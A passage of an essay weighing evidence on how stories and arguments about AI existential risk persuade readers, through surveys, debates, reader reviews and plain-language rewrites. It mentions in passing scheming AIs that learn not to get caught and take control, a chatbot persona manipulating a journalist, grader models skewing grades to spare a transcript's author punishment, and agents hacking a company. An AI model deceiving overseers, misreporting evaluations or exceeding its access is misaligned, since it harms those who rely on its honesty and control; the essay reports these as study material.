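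One of the four texts was built around an analogy and another around a story. In the analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please and some are scheming, and the child can't tell them apart, much as developers can't be sure why an AI behaves well in training. In the story, companies train away each kind of misbehaviour they notice, until AIs that have learned not to get caught run everything. The other two texts reported experts' fears and explained how an AI might take its goals too literally.

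| Text, with 25 readers each | Average time (minutes) | More concerned | Concern score, −1 to 3 | Support for regulation, −1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' fears | 1:37 | 80% | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal goals | 3:05 | 72% | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Analogy of the eight-year-old | 3:11 | 80% | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story of gradual loss of control | 4:11 | 84% | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The story did best and the analogy did about as well as the plainer texts, but the differences aren't statistically significant. In the published answers, concern scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1. With 25 readers per text, the best and worst of four equally effective texts would typically differ by about 0.45 points by chance, and the actual gap was 0.64. The story was also the longest text, opened with real incidents and contained a debate about whether to regulate AI companies. That debate may be why its readers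 became more supportive of regulation.

Wilson describes the effect on concern as moderate, citing a Cohen's f of 0.228. But this statistic measures how much the four texts differed in their effect, so it would be zero even if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

The figure of 79 percent has problems of its own. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned", so a person clicking at random would have reported more concern 60 percent of the time. A more basic difficulty is that people have to work out how they changed, which means comparing their present view with the one they would have had without the text:

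change = view after reading − view without reading

Respondents know their present view but have to guess what it would be if they hadn't seen the material. Graham and Coppock (2021) explain in *Asking About Attitude Change* that many people don't attempt this comparison and simply report their present view. In a 2017 poll that asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, 29 percent said more likely. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway. Someone who already feared AI could likewise tell Wilson that she was "much more concerned" when his text had changed nothing.

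Graham and Coppock tested this explanation by letting randomly chosen people state their present opinion before the question about change. These people exaggerated the change much less, apparently because they had already said what they wanted to say. The researchers recommend asking for the present opinion first, then what it would have been without the information. The answer is still a guess, but it came closer to the effects they measured in randomised experiments.

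The choice of question can make a large difference. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39 percent of people asked directly said a new variant had made them more concerned about COVID, compared with 17 percent when the company used the two-step question. Wilson's 79 percent might shrink less, since his participants had only just read the text, but nobody can say how much to reduce it without a first survey or a control group.

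### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the before-and-after survey closest to the subject of parables. The survey took place at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

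The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore answer 70 percent and still think the overall risk is low. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

| Measure | Before | After |
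|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Mean confidence in the estimate, 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The abstract gives a rise in the median from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look larger than it was. Because people answered by choosing a range, a small shift in their answers can move the median by a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one, and the mean rose by about 6 points.

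Kestin and Soares calculate that the result is 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting explanation as it would be if rises and falls were equally likely. This rules out random fluctuation, but not the other explanations. Among people whose answers changed, 83 percent moved up. In Alexander's experiment on blog readers, the figure was about 90 percent in the placebo group, which read an essay unrelated to AI risk. The two surveys used different scales, but the placebo result shows that answers can move mostly upward without any argument for AI risk.

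Social pressure could easily have contributed, since the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Kestin and Soares say the anonymous polling reduced this pressure but didn't remove it. They take the rise in confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. But people who wanted to please the speaker might also have reported more confidence, and nobody tested what the audience had understood.

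The two researchers also ran the event, and Soares heads an institute that campaigns on the issue. They had an interest in finding that the evening worked, though that is no reason to doubt the figures, and they discuss most of these limitations openly. The audience was also unusual, because people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to take the idea seriously already. Their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, while the Americans in the AI Impacts survey started at 11 percent, although the survey question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development.

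A reader of the book's parable about aliens and their nests can't ask what happens if developers try hard to give AI human values. At the Harvard event, Kestin put objections like this to Soares, including the suggestion that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience's estimates still rose, whereas estimates fell when AI Impacts listed objections under its arguments without replies. Soares's replies may explain the difference, but the two audiences also differed in most other ways.

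A debate in Toronto in June 2023 went slightly the other way. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 points against the motion. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, explains that the voting system failed, so the audience voted later by email. A commenter there gives the final result as 64 percent in favour, down from 67. Because the number of late votes is unknown, such a small change may not reflect a real shift in opinion.

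Von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, suspects that newcomers to the subject found their case hard to follow, and that everyone already knew the reply that people have always feared new technology. This is speculation, but the sceptical case can be easier for lay people to follow.

### Newcomers and experts

The most striking result from Harvard is that people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

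| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The figure for experts comes from only two people, who each lowered their estimate by about 20 points, so it is very weak evidence that experts found the case unconvincing. The figure for newcomers is more reliable because nobody in that group lowered their estimate. But with only 15 people, the true share who would raise their estimates could be anywhere from about a third to five-sixths.

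Part of the pattern is to be expected if people weigh new information against what they already know. Suppose two listeners start at 50 percent and hear a speaker argue for 95 percent. A newcomer who gives the talk a quarter of the weight in her new estimate moves up by 0.25 × 45, or about 11 points. A well-read listener who has heard most of it before and gives it a fifteenth of the weight moves up by 3 points. A dry lecture could produce the same pattern as a parable, so the result doesn't favour either.

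The way the researchers measured familiarity may have exaggerated the pattern. They asked about it only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known very little beforehand. They also couldn't tell which of the 40 people who completed only the first survey were newcomers. If some newcomers disliked the talk and left early, newcomers as a group would look easier to persuade than they were. Newcomers may also be more open to social pressure, because they have less reason to trust their own first answer.

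A ceiling effect is a less likely explanation, since the groups had similar average estimates before the talk. It is still possible, because groups with similar averages can have different spreads. If half the experts had started near 0 and half near 100, many would have had little room to move further in the direction they already leaned.

Randomised experiments give the pattern some support. Ashkinaze and colleagues found larger effects among people less familiar with the issue, though on the topic of satellites the difference was clear only in comparison with unrelated writing. Alexander found a similar difference, but it could have been due to chance. A first encounter with the argument therefore seems likely to move lay readers more than a later one does.

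A larger change in opinion isn't necessarily better informed. Before the Harvard event, estimates had no clear relation to familiarity, but afterwards people who knew less tended to give higher estimates. They may have overreacted to a mostly one-sided case, or people who knew more may have been too attached to their earlier opinions.

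## What readers and reviewers report

In reviews, comments and forum posts, readers describe the passages that helped, bored or offended them. These accounts sometimes show which part of a text affected people, which before-and-after surveys don't. They can't show how common a reaction is, because people who felt little rarely write about the text.

Comments on Alexander's 2016 experiment show that testimony can be misleading. A commenter at Slate Star Codex noted that readers had seemed to hate Tim Urban's Wait But Why essay more than any of the others. One critic complained that its graphs of human progress had no units, and said she would normally have stopped reading after two paragraphs. Yet the essay persuaded about as many people as the others did. Another commenter, who had first learned about AI risk from the essay, noticed the same faults in the graphs and then looked for more serious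 reading.

### The style of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book disagree sharply about its parables and prose. When Soares announced the book, he quoted the actor Stephen Fry, who said its analogies and parables explained AI to the general reader better than any other book he had read on the subject. Urban praised its parables and "crystal-clear explainers". Publishers print only favorable comments, however, and both men were already familiar with the subject. Fry said he had waded through scores of books on it.

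The reviewer in *Book Review*, from the AI publication Transformer, thought the parables often made their point but were needlessly self-referential; one opens by reminding readers that it is just a parable. The reviewer also called the sentence structures "torturous" and complained that the book spends five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl but doesn't properly explain some technical terms. In a *Washington Post* review extracted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), Grace Byron writes that the parables sometimes read like gibberish, "talking both down and up to the reader".

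In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier writes that many of the examples in Yudkowsky and Soares's book don't quite make sense. One is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show that AIs can develop in alien ways, but Collier points out that jealousy is easy for people to understand. Simpler wording wouldn't help, because the example doesn't fit the claim.

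In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of the book's prose. An AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, he calls the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. He would happily recommend the book to lay readers, although its thesis didn't persuade him. He also admits he is a huge fan of Yudkowsky's fiction. One of Transformer's readers also found the book quite readable, but suspected that years of reading Yudkowsky's blog posts had helped.

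Changing Lanes' *Book Review* begins with its own parable, in which a sage warns an adventurer that a djinn will kill everyone and adds that this would be "super inconvenient". The reviewer is mocking the book's flippancy, such as its description of nuclear holocaust as "a bad day", and thinks it will alienate the policymakers the book needs to convince. A commenter was less sure, because politicians spend so much time on Twitter.

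The same reviewer objects to an analogy that much of the argument relies on. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a self-driving taxi whose navigation system has to work in any city, so it learns to build a map and plan routes. They argue that this kind of general skill leads an AI to want things. The reviewer replies that a chess program defends its queen without wanting anything.

By the time the newsletter reposted the review in 2026, an experiment reported by Anthropic had made the reviewer start to reconsider this point, which the analogy had failed to do. AI models grading transcripts gave favourable grades about 74 percent of the time when told that an unfavourable grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a favourable grade would. The reviewer took this as a sign that the models were acting on expected consequences, which is a step towards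 having goals. The reviewer's opinion of the prose stayed the same.

In *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, Tom Johnson (2026), a technical writer, says he enjoyed the parables and suspects they account for the book's popularity. But he says he is no more concerned about superintelligence than before, because a writer can twist a story to prove almost anything. The djinn parable is a good example. Johnson also says that he has never seen an AI pursue its own aims, and that no parable affects him as much as the image of a mushroom cloud. He wrote this about six months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so he might think differently now.

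### Readers new to the subject

Most of these reviewers already knew the debate. Collier writes that she can't begin to guess whether newcomers will find the book convincing, and Transformer's reviewer concedes that general readers may like the style. A Goodreads reviewer who had seen the arguments before expected the parable about nests to be "head-scratching" for anyone who didn't know where it was going. Another reviewer loved the parables but feared that they would go over some readers' heads.

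A few Goodreads reviewers seem to be the lay readers that the others were guessing about. One, Faith, says that a lot of the book was over her head but that she "definitely understood the hypothetical scenarios". This is some evidence that a reader can understand a story when an explanation is too hard to follow. But she reports only that she felt she understood, and a reader can follow what Sable does without being able to say why a real AI would do it.

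Another reader, Murtaza, says he knows little about how AI is developed. He found the risk plausible and disturbing, but disliked the "patronizing dumbed-down tone and storytelling schtick". The economist Jason Furman enjoyed the parables and expects to remember several of them, but the book didn't convince him at all. Whether readers like a parable is therefore a poor guide to whether they believe its conclusion.

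A reader's summary of the argument is better evidence of comprehension than a claim to have understood it. Mark Huntington (2026), a family physician, reviewed the book in the journal *Family Medicine*, praising its nontechnical language and calling its tone "not shrill". He summarizes the basic case correctly, including the point that an AI could compete with people for resources without hating them. He hardly uses the parables in his summary, so they may not be what helped him understand the argument. He also doesn't say how much he knew beforehand or whether he changed his mind.

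Readers also draw on stories they already know. One Goodreads reviewer, who said the book "scared the hell out of" them, explained the problem of giving an AI the right values by recalling Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Asimov's robots seem to have helped this reader make sense of Yudkowsky's argument, although Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people kept bringing them up.

A parable can also lose its force once readers use real AI. Another reviewer, Manny, remembers taking the paperclip maximiser very seriously when he read about it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. After a few hours with ChatGPT in 2023, he decided that real AIs were nothing like the maximiser, because ChatGPT was poor at arithmetic but good at moral reasoning. The story had led him to expect a machine that seemed morally blind, although a machine can understand morality without caring about it.

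About 5,300 people have rated the book on Goodreads, and 73 percent of them gave it four or five stars. These ratings combine opinions of the prose, the argument and the cause. Supporters also had a reason to rate it, because Soares had asked people to do whatever they could to help the book attract attention. Of the 30 reviews the site shows first, three came from accounts with no other reviews. All three were enthusiastic and appeared within two days of publication.

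### Simple words that still confuse

*The Best Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a 2024 post whose title uses a nickname for Yudkowsky, criticises attempts to explain AI risk by shortening and simplifying the text. It describes three ways this goes wrong.

In the first, the writer simplifies the words but not the ideas. The example is a summary written for AI Impacts of the argument that people don't understand the AI systems they build. The author expects most people to understand the words in one step "individually, but not together". The post includes two rewrites of this step. In the author's, the computer "learns to produce certain desired outputs" without anyone telling it how. In the one by Anthropic's Claude, developers keep "tweaking random systems until they do what we want".

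The author preferred the first version, but a commenter preferred Claude's because lay readers might not know the word "output". Both versions of the step have a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of about 9, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. Claude's phrase is easier to picture, but if developers keep going until the system does what they want, a reader may wonder what there is to worry about.

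Another commenter replied that a text's difficulty has little to do with individual words, and gave the example "the old man the boat". The sentence has only one-syllable words and its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is −1.8, but most people have to read it twice to see that "man" is the verb.

The second mistake is keeping a distracting detail when shortening an argument. A friend of the author made a poster to explain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do many different tasks. It showed a narrow AI learning chess by playing, and an AGI inventing a chess AI to use as a tool. The author's partner took this to mean that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. The author's new poster shows three narrow AIs, for chess, chemistry and coding, next to one AGI that does several tasks.

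In the third, the writer shortens the text so much that it no longer sounds human. Another AI Impacts summary said that an orangutan uses a stick to control juice while humans control the orangutan, and asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The author's rewrite explains that chimpanzees are stronger than people but that people can destroy their habitats or put them in zoos, then asks whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

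Commenters disagreed about whether the revision was an improvement. One found the original question more direct, because it made them think about people inventing something more powerful than themselves. Another expected that readers who aren't used to thought experiments would object that orangutans can't invent humans. A third thought neither version was evidence about AI, since apes didn't train humans the way companies train AIs.

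The rewrite is easier to read, but it drops part of the analogy. In the original, the weaker species creates the stronger one, as people may do with AI. The chimps in the rewrite live alongside people and never made a choice they could regret. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which another commenter quoted, avoids this problem by describing the ancestors of gorillas as having created the human lineage "accidentally, to be sure". This wording keeps the link to invention while making clear that the gorillas' ancestors did not create humans on purpose.

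The author acknowledges relying on instinct and conversations rather than rigorous tests of the advice. AI Impacts' poll was also too small to confirm the diagnosis. A year later, the author still stood by the post and knew of someone using its advice, but had not heard whether it worked. A drama teacher who read the rewrites estimated that only about 10 of the 100 people he regularly meets would understand them with 20 seconds of attention. His estimate is also a guess, but he probably knows more lay readers than most people who write about AI risk do.

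The author also suggests imagining how a reader would summarise the argument if the explanation succeeded. Asking a real reader to summarise it would be a better test. The partner's reaction to the poster was such a test, and one person's misreading was enough to reveal the problem.

### When a story puts readers off

In 2022, a newcomer to effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good) described looking up AI existential risk online. The first results were about the paperclip maximiser and an AI that rapidly makes itself superintelligent. The newcomer thought, "this is stupid, and I'm not even going to bother thinking about it", and stopped there.

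A blogger's argument later made the newcomer reconsider. It left out rapid self-improvement and advanced nanotechnology, and began with things most people already accept, such as that computers are fast, store a lot of data and beat the best human chess players. The unfamiliar premises may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than the story, but the blogger's argument changed both. The newcomer was very confident that the average person would react the same way, but based this on little except personal experience. However, people who dismiss the paperclip story and never return to the subject don't write posts about it, so dismissal may be more common than such accounts suggest.

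Rebecca Friedman, the reader who gave up on Cantor's essay in 2016, had no trouble with the paperclip story. In her comment at Slate Star Codex, she says the academic style and the appeals to important people had already put her off when Cantor told her what she was thinking about the story. She felt patronised, although she knew he hadn't meant to insult her. Cantor replied that telling readers what they think is probably a habit worth breaking. He could have avoided the offence by attributing the objection to "many people" instead of to the reader.

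### Why people rejected a plain warning

In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why. For the 342 people who disagreed, it sorted the answers by theme, and an answer could count towards more than one.

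| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people dismissed the risk as science fiction, so writers may worry too much about this reaction. But the statement contained no story, and people who have just read about paperclips or Sable have more reason to think of science fiction. The wording may also have encouraged the most common answer by prompting people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Younger people gave that answer more often than older people (43 percent versus 28 percent), and many answers mentioned climate change.

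A writer could use these reasons to choose a parable. Bostrom's sparrows are a good reply to people who say AI isn't a threat yet, because the story is about learning to tame owls before one hatches. A parable about how a mind without a body could gain power would answer an objection that only two people raised. No parable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book or in Bostrom's does much to answer someone who thinks climate change is more urgent.

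Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they disagree, and may give reasons that they thought of only when asked. Someone might also have several reasons and mention only one. In either case, a parable could fully answer the stated objection without changing the person's opinion.
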